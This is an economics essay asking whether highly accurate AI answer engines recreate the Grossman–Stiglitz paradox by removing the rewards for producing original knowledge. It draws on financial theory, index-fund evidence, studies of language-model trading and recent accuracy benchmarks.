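# Does highly accurate AI recreate the paradox of informationally efficient markets for knowledge?

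## The paradox and the three rewards for original knowledge

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, published by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980, describes a paradox in the stock market that is now known as the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox. Suppose the price of a share already reflects everything that careful research into the company would find. Then nobody has a reason to pay for the research, because anyone can see the price for free. But if nobody does the research, the price can't reflect what it would have found.

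AI systems that answer questions accurately and almost for free raise a similar puzzle about knowledge in general. A tenant who wants to know what the city council decided about rents last night can ask such a system instead of reading the newspaper whose reporter attended the meeting. If the answer contains everything in the report, it is not obvious who will pay the reporter to attend the next meeting, or what information the system will then use. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) applies the 1980 reasoning about shares to news. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Stiglitz said more bluntly that "AI is basically stealing information from legacy media", and that this leaves those media without the resources or the incentive to produce more.

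### Prices that give everything away

A market is informationally efficient when prices "fully reflect all available information", a phrase Grossman and Stiglitz take from the economist Eugene Fama. Suppose an analyst spends a month counting cars outside a supermarket chain's shops and finds that trade is up. She and the few others who have counted buy shares, which pushes up the price, and people who have counted nothing infer good news from the rise. In a perfectly efficient market, the price adjusts so completely that it already reflects what she learned when she buys, and she earns nothing from her month of counting.

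Such a market cannot settle. If some traders pay for research and the price reveals all their findings, each of them can see that they would do just as well by stopping. Once they have all stopped, the price carries no information, and anyone who did a little research would have an advantage over everyone else. If the research is cheap enough to justify doing it for that advantage, somebody starts again. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that no competitive equilibrium exists, meaning there is no outcome in which every trader, taking the price as given, has no reason to change what they do.

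The 1980 paper explains that real markets function because of noise, meaning anything that stops a price from revealing all that informed traders know. People sometimes sell shares for personal reasons, such as buying a house, so an outsider who sees the price fall cannot tell whether bad news caused it. The price therefore reveals only part of what informed traders learned from their research, and they profit from the rest. Grossman and Stiglitz call the result "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium" and use a formal model to calculate its size.

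### Why it is hard to charge for knowledge

The paradox stems from an older problem, which is that knowledge is a public good, or very nearly one. Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid, as with a street lamp. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet give the example of people who read an expensively researched newspaper article and tell their friends what was in it. The friends are free-riding, because they use the knowledge without paying any of the cost of producing it. If enough people get their news this way, the newspaper cannot cover its costs.

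Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why an ordinary market cannot fix this. A seller of information loses control of it with the first sale, because the buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost. The buyer also cannot judge what the information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. Patents and similar rights help only in part, because no patent law could make everyone who uses a discovery pay for it. In Arrow's example, tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who later uses the metal for that property is using the discovery, and so is the next inventor, who takes the hint and tests chemically related metals.

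The problem is hard to solve because knowledge that already exists should be distributed free. Sharing it costs almost nothing, so any price above that cost keeps out somebody who could have used it. But a price of zero, as Arrow says, gives no incentive to do the research. Patents provide that incentive, but to the extent that they succeed in rewarding the inventor, people make less use of the invention.

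Unlike Arrow's seller, Grossman and Stiglitz's analyst doesn't try to sell what she knows. She trades on it quietly, but her trades move the price, which reveals her information to others. Arrow had also allowed for this, writing that productive use of information "is bound to reveal it, at least in part". Revelation here means that costly knowledge reaches people who did not pay for it, and this can happen through an AI answer as well as through a price. Before AI answers existed, much published knowledge had some accidental protection. Anyone could read it, but they had to find the right page, understand it and apply it to their own question, and they usually visited the people who had produced it along the way.

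### Where an answer engine gets its answers

An answer engine is an AI system that answers a question directly, using its training data or pages it retrieves, instead of only listing links. If someone asks how to clear weeds from a lawn, it returns a paragraph about herbicides and mulch, while an older search engine returned ten links to gardening sites. ChatGPT and the AI Overviews in Google Search both work this way.

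Training is the first route by which knowledge enters such a system. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company uses openly accessible internet content (web pages, public forums, blogs), material from partners, and information provided by users, human trainers and researchers. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and each attempt slightly adjusts the large set of numbers that make up the model. The model keeps no copy of the text. A forum post about fixing a faulty printer driver survives, if at all, as a faint influence on those numbers, and the model can restate the fix years later without any record of who found it.

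A model's training doesn't cover events after it ended, so answer engines also retrieve current pages. Google calls this retrieval-augmented generation in its guide for website owners. Its ranking system fetches relevant pages from the search index, and its AI system uses them to write a response with links. Google also runs several related queries at once, so the question about the lawn leads to searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. ChatGPT does something similar. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for CCR8 drug development in general and then, after reviewing the results, for conference news about one particular compound.

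Somebody had to make that compound, test it and report the results. Both routes start from original knowledge, which is a finding, report or solution that was not already available and that someone had to spend effort or money to obtain. Google makes much the same distinction in its guide when advising site owners on what to publish. It classes a list of seven tips for first-time home buyers as commodity content because it could have come from anyone, whereas an account by buyers who waived the inspection and looked inside the sewer line themselves is worth retrieving.

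The objection that AI systems now produce knowledge of their own is a good one when the answer follows from things already written down, as in mathematics, but it is much weaker for facts about a changing world. OpenAI increasingly uses synthetic data, which is training material that its models help generate, and Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet grant that AI has quickly answered questions that would have taken years. Stiglitz's remark to Fortune that AI has neither the interest nor the capacity to produce new quality information is therefore too strong for fields like mathematics. But computation over old text can't show how the council voted last night or whether the sewer has cracked since spring, so someone has to go and look or pay for an instrument that does.

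Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet (2026), in *AI and the Future of Humanity’s Knowledge*, therefore place the danger in a middle range of ability, where AI is good enough to destroy the incentives of human producers but not good enough to replace their investigations. They think present systems are in that range, but that the human advantage may narrow.

### Own use, audience and recognition

Because knowledge is so hard to sell, the people who produce it mostly rely on other rewards. There are three main ones, and a programmer, a newspaper and a scientist each illustrate one in fairly pure form.

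The programmer has a program that crashes. She spends an afternoon finding that two software libraries handle time zones differently, and fixes the fault. Her reward is a program that works, and she would have done the work even if nobody else ever heard of it. If she then posts the solution on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers where the number of new questions has fallen, the public benefits as a by-product. The supermarket analyst also works for own use, but the analyst's discovery is valuable only while other traders lack it, whereas the programmer's fix is just as useful to her after a thousand others have it.

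A newspaper has hardly any use for the facts it uncovers, such as that the mayor took a bribe, and instead earns its return from an audience. News attracted readers, and readers attracted advertisers, which Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call a "peculiar, but workable, solution" to the public-good problem. Online, much of that audience came through search engines. A referral is a visit that a search or answer engine sends to the site its information came from. According to a ProMarket article on research by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, a referral can bring the publisher advertising revenue, a subscription, data about the reader, and a reader who remembers its name.

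Scientists deliberately give their findings away. Eugene Garfield, in *Ownership Rights in Science*, reports the sociologist Robert Merton's 1957 thesis that recognition by peers is central to the reward system of science, which is why researchers care so much about who was first. They establish their claim to a finding by publishing it. Free copying does no harm under this arrangement, as long as copies credit the scientist. Arrow thought that an ideal socialist economy would entirely separate the reward for invention from any charge to its users, and academic science comes closer to that than most of the capitalist world does.

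Few real producers are motivated by only one of these rewards. People who answer questions on Stack Overflow also enjoy the standing it gives them, and reporters also like to win prizes. But the distinction is useful because accurate AI affects each reward in a different way.

AI weakens the own-use reward before any work takes place. The programmer asks for a fix, receives it and never spends the afternoon working it out. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a theoretical paper, models this kind of substitution. In its model, a person's effort to learn produces knowledge about their own situation and also a "thin" public signal that adds to what the community knows. When AI advice replaces that effort, the community loses the signal. An account of the paper from MIT uses investing as an example. People can now teach themselves finance from textbooks and online resources, but a future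 AI agent might recommend an investment suited to their circumstances, or trade for them. The better its recommendations, the less anyone gains from learning the subject.

Answer engines reduce the audience reward after the work is done. A newspaper has paid a reporter to sit through a meeting, but the answer engine passes on what she learned, and a reader who would have visited the newspaper's site does not. The threat to recognition is the loss of the name. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet observe that an AI answer may leave its sources unclear and that a synthesis of many sources reduces the demand to see any one of them. Google and OpenAI do attach links to answers that draw on retrieved pages. A link that nobody follows is worth almost nothing to a newspaper that depends on advertising, though it may still be worth something to a scientist if the people who see it include those who award jobs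 and grants.

A result about news therefore does not automatically hold for science. The economist Wei Li (2025) makes this point in *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem”*, cautioning against reading Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model too generally. Li argues that most news depends on attention for its revenue, whereas research can also draw on patents, licences, subscriptions and grants. She leaves open whether the difference is one of kind or only of degree. If answer engines become the usual way to reach all knowledge, and steer users away from its originators, science could move closer to the position of newspapers.

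### What would count as the same paradox

Li calls the mechanism "a modern echo of the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox". For AI to recreate that paradox, better answers must themselves reduce the production of the knowledge they reveal. The test case is an answer engine whose answers become correct and complete more often while nothing else about it changes. AI has recreated the paradox if fewer people then find things out because the answers have removed the reward for doing so, but not if knowledge production falls for some other reason.

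Several worries fail this test. A newspaper that replaces its copy editors with software has cut jobs, but it may be able to afford more reporting as a result. Mass-produced falsehoods, a major subject of Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's paper, could do more damage than anything discussed here, but they would do it even if AI answers never contained a true fact. Loss of readers is harder to classify. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet distinguish a "competitive effect", in which platforms draw attention away from the press, from a "theft effect", in which they do so using information taken from the press. A video site that draws readers away with cooking clips harms newspapers without revealing anything they found out. Only the theft effect fits the paradox, and a newspaper's falling revenue does not by itself show which effect is at work.

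Li notes that the false statements AI systems still make partly keep people from abandoning the original sources, and that this restraint weakens as accuracy improves. Errors in AI answers therefore serve some of the same function as noise in a share price. Unlike most complaints about AI, the concern that people will abandon original sources becomes stronger as the systems improve.

AI could still increase the total amount of original knowledge, even though revelation tends to reduce it. AI makes research and writing cheaper, and an answer engine may spread a finding to people who would never have come across it and now want to read more. Li asks for a threshold that would show when the loss of visits outweighs the gain in readership. Judging a particular field requires at least a rough estimate of both.

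Not every fall in research is a loss. Grossman and Stiglitz expressly left open whether informationally efficient markets would be socially desirable, and Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet concede that people sometimes spend too much on information, for instance when the whole profit comes from having it slightly earlier than others. If a thousand programmers would each lose an afternoon to the same time-zone problem, an answer engine that spares 999 of them does only good. There is a loss if the first programmer no longer looks for the cause, or finds it and tells nobody.

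## The stock market: the original model and its tests

Grossman and Stiglitz backed up their argument with a small model of a share market. It shows how much of the analysts' research the price reveals and how many analysts the market can support. Its main result, a surprising one, is that the amount of noise determines how many people do research but doesn't affect how much the price reveals, as long as there is some noise. With no noise at all, the market has no equilibrium.

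### How the model works

Traders choose between a safe asset and a risky share. The return on the share, u, has two parts:

u = θ + ε

Theta (θ) is the part that research can uncover, such as the rise in the supermarket chain's trade. Epsilon (ε) is the part that nobody can know beforehand, such as a warehouse fire next spring. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Any trader can learn θ by paying c. The fraction λ (lambda) of traders who pay are called informed, and the rest see only the price.

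An informed trader buys this many shares:

(θ − RP) / (a × Var ε)

Here *P* is the price, *R* is what a dollar in the safe asset grows to, Var is variance (how widely something varies), and *a* measures how much the trader dislikes risk. She buys more when *θ* is high compared with what the same money would earn in the safe asset, and less when the unknowable part of the return varies more. Her wealth doesn't appear in the formula. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, and it makes the model solvable.

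Noise enters through the supply of shares, x, which varies at random as people sell for personal reasons, and which uninformed traders can't observe. Once supply equals demand, seeing the price is equivalent to seeing this:

θ − (a × Var ε / λ) × (x − average x)

The uninformed traders therefore see θ with an error. The error grows with the swings in supply, and shrinks as λ rises because a larger group of informed traders places larger orders in response to the same news. The uninformed traders have watched prices and returns long enough to know how the two move together, and they make the best estimate of θ that the price allows.

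Next, λ adjusts. Each additional researcher makes research less profitable for the others, partly because the price reveals more and partly because fewer uninformed traders remain to profit from. People switch from one group to the other until both do equally well, counting the cost of research. That happens when

Var(u given the price) / Var(u given θ) = e^(2ac)

The left side is the ratio of the uncertainty of someone who sees only the price to that of someone who knows θ. If the ratio is higher than the right side, research is worth more than it costs, and more people pay for it. If it is lower, some people stop paying.

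The key result follows in a few steps. Someone who knows θ still faces Var ε. Someone who knows only the price also faces whatever part of Var θ the price leaves unexplained. That part is (1 − ρ²) × Var θ, where ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and θ. It equals 0 if the price reveals nothing about θ and 1 if it reveals everything. Writing n for Var θ / Var ε, the condition becomes 1 + n(1 − ρ²) = e^(2ac), and so

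ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

The price reveals more when research is cheaper, when traders are less risk-averse, or when research uncovers a larger share of what there is to know. The variance of supply does not appear in the formula. If supply becomes noisier, the price at first reveals less, which makes research more profitable. More traders then do research, until the price reveals as much as it did before.

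### A worked example

Suppose both variances are 1, so n = 1, and a = 1 and c = 0.1. Then ρ² = 1 − (e^0.2 − 1), or about 0.78, which means the price reveals 78% of what research can find. An informed trader faces a variance of 1 and an uninformed one 1.22, a gap just large enough to justify the cost of 0.1. The price reveals 89% if the cost halves and 51% if it doubles.

The number of researchers needed to keep the price at 78% depends heavily on the noise:

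| Variance of supply | Traders who do research | What the price reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 84% | 78% |
| 0.05 | 42% | 78% |
| 0.01 | 19% | 78% |
| 0.0001 | 2% | 78% |
| 0 | no equilibrium | no equilibrium |

The result holds only up to a supply variance of about 0.28. At that point every trader is already informed, so no one is left to become informed as noise increases, and the price starts to reveal less.

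### Why the market fails without noise

In the last row of the table, the supply of shares is fixed. If even a few traders do research, only θ moves the price, so uninformed traders can infer θ from the price and face the same variance of 1 as informed traders. The informed traders gain nothing from the 0.1 they spend on research, so they stop doing it.

If nobody does research, every trader faces a variance of 2. Paying 0.1 for research would halve that variance, which is worth up to about 0.35 in this example, so every trader wants to do it and no value of λ is stable. If research costs more than 0.35, there is an equilibrium, but nobody does research in it.

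The failure is abrupt. With a tiny amount of noise, 2% of traders are enough to keep the price at 78%, because almost nothing else moves it. Trading also falls toward zero as noise disappears, since traders with nearly the same beliefs have little reason to trade. Grossman and Stiglitz point out that a market costs money to run, so it would close for lack of trade before the noise reached zero.

Better research can cause the same failure. If research uncovers everything, so that ε disappears, informed traders place enormous orders on any gap between θ and the price, and their orders reveal θ. Again no equilibrium exists, however much random supply there is. Opening more markets can also cause it. Suppose a second security pays out only when the share does better than average. Its price gives uninformed traders another signal of θ, and they can compare the two prices to separate news from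 changes in supply.

### Who pays for the research

Informed traders can make money only if other traders lose it. Dow and Gorton (2006), in *Noise Traders*, explain that the losers are people who trade for reasons unrelated to information, and that their losses cover the cost of research. In the supermarket example, the seller who needs a deposit for a house unknowingly pays for part of the car counting by accepting slightly less for her shares than they are worth.

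Economists have not settled who the noise traders are. Losing a job can force someone to sell shares, but few such events force anyone to buy them. Foolish traders should run out of money unless something stops clever ones from fully exploiting them. Dow and Gorton suggest that professional fund managers who have found no useful information trade anyway, so that their clients will think they have.

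### Replies from financial theory

Martin Hellwig objected in 1980 that the traders in Grossman's models were "slightly schizophrenic", because they work out other people's information from the price yet ignore the effect of their own trades on it. He solved this by modelling a very large market, where one trader's effect on the price is negligible and ignoring it is no mistake. He also gave each trader a separate piece of information. In Grossman and Stiglitz's 1980 model, all informed traders learn the same fact, which Diamond and Verrecchia compare to a private weather forecast.

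*Noise and aggregation of information in large markets* (García and Urošević, 2004) shows that large markets can also support paid research. But the result requires total noise to grow with the number of traders, even if the noise per trader shrinks to zero. Hellwig's solution makes the traders consistent but does not remove the need for noise.

The opposite approach lets traders recognise that they move the price. Jackson (1991), in *Equilibrium, Price Formation, and the Value of Private Information*, proved that such traders may pay for information even though the price reveals all of it. A trader who takes the price as given thinks it will contain the information whether or not she pays, but these traders know that their own orders put the information there. The argument suits a market with a few large investors better than one with thousands of small traders, each of whom is nearly right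 to take the price as given.

In *The Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Muendler (2007) traces the paradox to the assumption that there are infinitely many traders. He assumes a finite number, still with a price that reveals everything, so if one investor buys the information, all of them have it. In the first version of his model, investors can only move money between a share and a bond, and none of them wants the information, even for free. Knowing more about the share makes it less risky, so investors bid up its price and earn less from holding it. A market without research is therefore a stable outcome, contrary to Grossman and Stiglitz's claim that somebody would always gain by starting to do research.

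In the second version, investors also decide how much to save after the information arrives, which makes the information more useful. If it is cheap enough, exactly one investor buys it and the rest learn it from the price. The buyer must own a fairly typical number of shares, between about 0.6 and 3.5 times the average by Muendler's formula, assuming a safe return of 2% and ignoring the cost of the information. This version shows that free-riding need not reduce research to zero, but it applies only to information that a single investor would buy for her own benefit, and it leaves no room for competing analysts.

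Two other replies do not rely on noise traders. Vives (2014), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, assumes that the asset is worth different amounts to different traders. Research tells each trader something about her own valuation that she could not learn from the price alone, so she still has a reason to do research. This works only if the valuations are not too closely correlated, which is a problem for ordinary shares. Dow and Gorton argue that everyone with the same information about a share's future payments would value it nearly the same.

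Dugast and Foucault's work on data, discussed below, keeps noise in the market, but Breugem (2026), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, argues that economists needed noise only because they had assumed constant absolute risk aversion. Suppose three equally wealthy groups of investors bet on a drug trial. Each group starts from even odds and has its own independent evidence. In one case they put the chance of success at 90%, 60% and 60%, and in another all three put it at 70%. Combining the evidence properly means multiplying the odds, which gives about 20 to 1 in the first case and 13 to 1 in the second. If the investors have logarithmic utility, a standard alternative under which people take larger risks as they become richer, and each group uses only its own evidence, the price settles at the average of their estimates. That average is 70% in both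 cases, so an outsider can't tell from the price which case holds. Under constant absolute risk aversion, which the 1980 model assumed, the two prices would differ.

Breugem's calculations for three groups show that some information stays hidden even when investors also learn from the price, so research keeps its value. If he is right, real markets don't need people who trade at random. But research is still profitable only because the price doesn't reveal everything, which is the core of Grossman and Stiglitz's argument.

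### Whether the lost research was worth having

Jack Hirshleifer had raised a different doubt in 1971, before the model existed. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) summarises his distinction between discovering what would otherwise stay hidden and trading early on facts that will come out anyway, which brings private profit but little social value. If the supermarket chain is about to publish its sales, the analyst who counts cars gains at the expense of whoever sold her the shares, and her work brings little benefit to anyone else.

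Hirshleifer also showed that information can do harm by arriving too soon. Two farmers who fear different kinds of weather can insure each other, but not once they know from a reliable forecast which of them will lose the crop. Similarly, some of Muendler's investors would pay to prevent the research because it removes their chance to share risk.

This objection accepts the mathematics of the paradox but questions how much the paradox matters. That depends on whether anyone, such as a bank lending to the supermarket or a rival considering building next door, uses the share price to make decisions. Nobody in the 1980 model does. The share's payoff doesn't depend on its price, so the model can show how much research disappears but not how much the loss harms society.

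### Index funds

Index funds offer a way to test the theory. They buy every share in a list such as the S&P 500 and do no research on individual companies, so their investors free-ride on people who do, much as users of an answer engine may. *On Index Investing* (Coles, Heath and Ringgenberg, 2022) adds an index fund to the Grossman–Stiglitz model. In the model, as indexing becomes cheaper, more people choose it and total research falls. The price stays equally informative, because any loss of accuracy would make research profitable again and draw some investors back to it.

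Testing this prediction required companies whose index-fund ownership changed for reasons unrelated to their business. The test used the yearly revision of two lists of American companies, the Russell 1000 for the 1,000 largest and the Russell 2000 for the next 2,000. Index funds usually hold the companies on a list in proportion to their size. A company at the bottom of the Russell 1000 is therefore a tiny part of the holdings of funds that track that list, but if it moves to the top of the Russell 2000, it becomes one of the largest holdings of funds that track the second list. After such a move, index funds owned about 2% more of the company, and active funds owned less by a similar amount.

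Research then fell on all three measures that Coles and colleagues used for 2007 to 2016. Google searches for the stock declined by 3.8%, views of its filings on the US regulator's website by 14.1%, and the number of analyst reports by 10.8%. Yet they found no change in the accuracy of prices. In one test, they checked whether prices kept drifting after companies announced their earnings, which would mean that traders had been slow to absorb the news. Searches and page views are rough measures of research because they also count idle curiosity, so the fall in analyst reports is stronger evidence that research declined.

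Sammon (2025), in *Passive Ownership and Price Informativeness*, reached a different conclusion by measuring how much prices anticipate earnings before companies announce them. He estimates that 30 years of growth in passive ownership, such as index investing, reduced the information in prices before announcements by about a quarter of its average level, or a sixth of a standard deviation.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Coles and colleagues studied a 2% change in ownership, and the smallest effects they could reliably detect were between a sixth and a third of a standard deviation. Sammon's estimate covers a much larger change in ownership. If accuracy falls roughly in proportion to passive ownership, the decline his estimate implies for a 2% change would have been too small for the Russell test to detect. The test's null result therefore rules out a sudden, large drop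 in accuracy but not a gradual decline as passive ownership grows.

Index funds may not always discourage research, and might even encourage it. In Buss and Sundaresan's *More Risk, More Information*, passive ownership makes it cheaper for a company to raise money, so the company takes on riskier projects, which gives active investors more reason to study it.

### Cheap data and deep research

In the 1980 model, cheaper research always makes the price more informative, but the model includes only one kind of research. *Data abundance and asset price informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2018) includes two kinds, a rough signal that traders can buy immediately and a precise one that takes longer to produce. For the supermarket chain, the rough signal might be an automatic count of cars in satellite pictures, and the precise one might come from a month spent studying its accounts, suppliers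 and leases.

When the rough signal becomes cheaper, more people trade on it and the price moves before the careful analyst has finished. Part of what she finds is already in the price, so her work earns less and fewer people pay for it. If enough of the deep research disappears, the price can end up less informative than before, even though traders have more data. An earlier version by Foucault and Dugast, in *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness*, includes an exception for early data that are very unreliable. Trades based on bad data can push the price the wrong way, so a trader with better information can still profit.

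A similar shift can happen within one analyst's work. *Does Big Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* models analysts who divide their effort between short-term and long-term forecasts. In the model, analysts' short-term forecasts improve when short-term data become cheaper, but they may collect less information about the distant future, which can make their long-term forecasts worse.

The benefits of more data may also be uneven. *Where Has All the Big Data Gone?* reports that prices have become less informative for the average listed American company. In its model, growth in data processing can make the prices of large companies more informative and those of small companies less so. A change in the mix of company sizes is also part of its explanation for the average decline, so cheap data need not be the only cause.

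### Language models in the market

Language models make it much cheaper to interpret public news. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, since extended), Lopez-Lira and Tang had GPT-4 classify news headlines about 4,123 American stocks as good, bad or neutral for the companies concerned. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended, so it could not have learned the outcomes in training. On about 90% of days, a portfolio based on its answers matched the direction of the market's first reaction. Nobody could have traded on that reaction, but prices also tended to keep moving in the same direction for another day or two. Buying the stocks with good news and selling those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs, which only traders with very low costs could have turned into a profit.

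The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. The 1980 model would lead us to expect this decline. As more traders use the same tool, the price comes to reflect what the tool can find, and using it earns less.

Lopez-Lira and Tang are right to call this evidence only "suggestive". OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so more than half of the total fall took place before most investors could have used it. Some trading firms already had their own language models, which could have contributed to the early fall, but the first figure covers just one quarter, and other changes in the market could have had the same effect. Chen and colleagues, who include Lopez-Lira and Tang, nevertheless take the decline as a sign that AI may change the incentives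 to acquire information.

Reporters and the companies themselves had produced the news, and GPT-4 only judged what it meant for the share price. A fall in the profit from interpreting headlines weakens the incentive to interpret them, but does not by itself reduce anyone's incentive to gather new information, such as by visiting a supplier or counting cars.

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) builds a model around this distinction. Each investor has a private clue about a company and can also use AI to analyse public records. As the AI gets better at predicting sales from published reports, the clue adds less to the forecast, so the investor trades on it less and the price reflects less of it. In one example, the precision with which prices reveal new private information falls by about 16%, from 2.47 to 2.07, once investors have adopted advanced AI and retrained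 their systems.

The same trades make prices more useful to people with weaker tools, because the prices reflect analysis those people could not have done themselves. Shimao also simulated markets in which neural networks learn to forecast and trade. As stronger AI spread, the improvement in forecasts from seeing the price grew by 12.4% for an observer with limited computing power and shrank by 6.8% for an advanced observer. The benefit to an investor of upgrading from the weaker system to the stronger one fell by 44%. So the Grossman–Stiglitz mechanism applies to computation as well, because an investor has less reason to do an analysis when other people's trades have already put its results into the price.

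Evidence from outside the simulations is consistent with this but shows smaller effects. Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol the same financial data on 50 company-quarters, along with an invented private estimate of the next earnings surprise. When the data included past market returns, the newer model changed its forecast about 6% less in response to the private estimate. No money was at stake in these forecasts. The investors in Shimao's model receive their private clues free, so the 16% drop measures how much less they use information they already have. If clues cost money, some investors would presumably not look for them, because they would be worth less in trading, and the loss would be greater.

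## An answer engine in place of the market price

Traders in the share market keep doing research because the price reveals only part of what they find. An answer engine has no market price, and its users don't trade with each other, but they face much the same choice as Grossman and Stiglitz's traders. They can spend time or money to find something out, or they can get for free what other people's research has already revealed. A small model shows how far the argument applies to answer engines. The model doesn't come from a published paper, and its numbers are invented.

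### A model of asking and researching

Suppose a correct answer to a question is worth v to the person who needs it, and a wrong answer is worth nothing. She can research the question herself, which costs c and always gives the correct answer, or she can ask an answer engine for free. The engine is right only if somebody has published an answer that is still current and the engine passes it on correctly. Call the share of questions with a current answer s, and the share of those answers that the engine passes on correctly T. The engine is then right with probability

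q = T × s

Research leaves her with v − c, while asking is worth q × v on average. The two are equally good when

q = 1 − c/v

If the engine is right more often than this, people stop researching and ask it instead. Old answers then go out of date with nothing to replace them, and s falls until research is worth doing again. If the engine is right less often, people return to research and s rises. With v = 10 and c = 2, the engine therefore settles at being right 80% of the time. If a wrong answer also did the user harm equal to 10, that figure would rise to 90%, because people would need the engine to be more accurate before they relied on it.

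The formula does not contain T, so raising T does not make the engine more accurate in the long run. Suppose T rises from 0.85 to 1. At first the engine is right 94% of the time instead of 80%, so most people who were still researching stop. The share of questions with a current answer then falls from 94% to 80%, and the engine is again right 80% of the time. Similarly, a fall in noise does not make the price more informative in Grossman and Stiglitz's market. Users do not gain in the long run either. Someone who asks the engine gets 8 on average, and someone who researches gets 10 − 2 = 8, which is what everyone would get without the engine.

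The amount of research depends on how quickly answers go stale. Let δ (delta) be the rate at which current answers stop being correct, and k the rate at which people research each question. They can't tell which questions lack a current answer, so they research all questions equally often. The share s is steady when new answers appear as fast as old ones expire, which happens when

s = k/(k + δ)

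This gives the following results for v = 10 and c = 2:

| Answers passed on correctly (T) | Questions with a current answer (s) | Engine is right (q) | Research per question (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 94% | 80% | 16δ |
| 90% | 89% | 80% | 8δ |
| 95% | 84% | 80% | 5.3δ |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 4δ |

If an answer lasts a year on average and 100 people a year need it, 16 of them research it when T is 85%, but only 4 do when T is 100%.

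Much of the lost research was duplication. When 16 people a year research a question, 94% of their work repeats an answer that is already current. Research that supplies a missing answer falls much less, from 0.94 to 0.80 a year. But the share of questions without a current answer rises from one in seventeen to one in five.

As answers expire more slowly (δ approaches zero), research also approaches zero, while the engine stays right 80% of the time. The market behaves similarly as noise disappears. But with no noise at all, the market has no equilibrium, whereas if answers never expire, people research until the engine is right 80% of the time and then stop for good.

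AI can also make research cheaper, which works in the opposite direction. If the cost c falls from 2 to 1, the engine settles at 90%, and research with a perfect T rises from 4δ to 9δ. Research would return to 16δ only if c fell to about 0.59.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) suggests another offsetting benefit. AI may help people share more of what they learn, for example by turning a programmer's one-off fix into documentation that others can reuse. In this model, more sharing would not improve accuracy. If twice as many findings reached the public, half as much research would keep the engine at 80%, so people would do half as much.

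### If the engine flags what it doesn't know

All this assumes that users can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose instead that the engine reliably flags every question for which it has no current answer. Everyone then asks the engine first, takes the answer if there is one, and researches the question if it is flagged, because 8 is better than nothing. The first person to research a flagged question supplies the answer for everyone else, as long as she publishes it.

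If 100 people a year ask a question, T is perfect and answers last a year, the share of questions with a current answer rises from 80% to 99%. People research each question about once a year instead of 4 times. The shortage disappears even though people do less research, because almost none of it is wasted. A fall in research is therefore weak evidence of harm unless the quality of the available answers falls too.

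Users also need to know roughly how accurate the unflagged answers are. If they overestimate the accuracy of an engine without flags by ten percentage points, they keep relying on it until it is right only 70% of the time. Those who ask then get 7 on average, less than if the engine had never existed. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems, either missing the signs of an error or trusting the system's judgement over their own.

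### How accurate answer engines are in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software, counts wrong answers separately from refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best, answering 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) was 67, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong and 9% were partial or missing. Excluding that 9%, about 87% of its answers were correct, so the user in the model would accept them without checking.

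Claude Fable 5.2 flags its ignorance less reliably. When it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 did so only 4% of the time, which is close to the reliable flag in the model. But a low figure doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small language model, scored 8%, and a system that refused every question would score 0%.

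Flagging a stale answer is harder, because a page that was correct last year may look the same after the rules have changed. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, but that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, missed a policy change, or presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Better recall would not prevent outdated answers, and a user who saw no warning would have no particular reason to check.

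Links to sources could let people check answers easily, but the links in Google's AI Overviews have become less useful for this. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an analysis that the start-up Oumi did for the New York Times, covering 4,326 searches. The Overviews were right 85% of the time with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether answers were correct and adjusted for GPT-5's error rate, which people had checked by hand. Google says the study has "serious holes".

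Chatbots lost one kind of warning sign, the refusal to answer, when they gained web search. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading AI tools declined to answer 31% of questions about false news claims in August 2024 but none a year later. The share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

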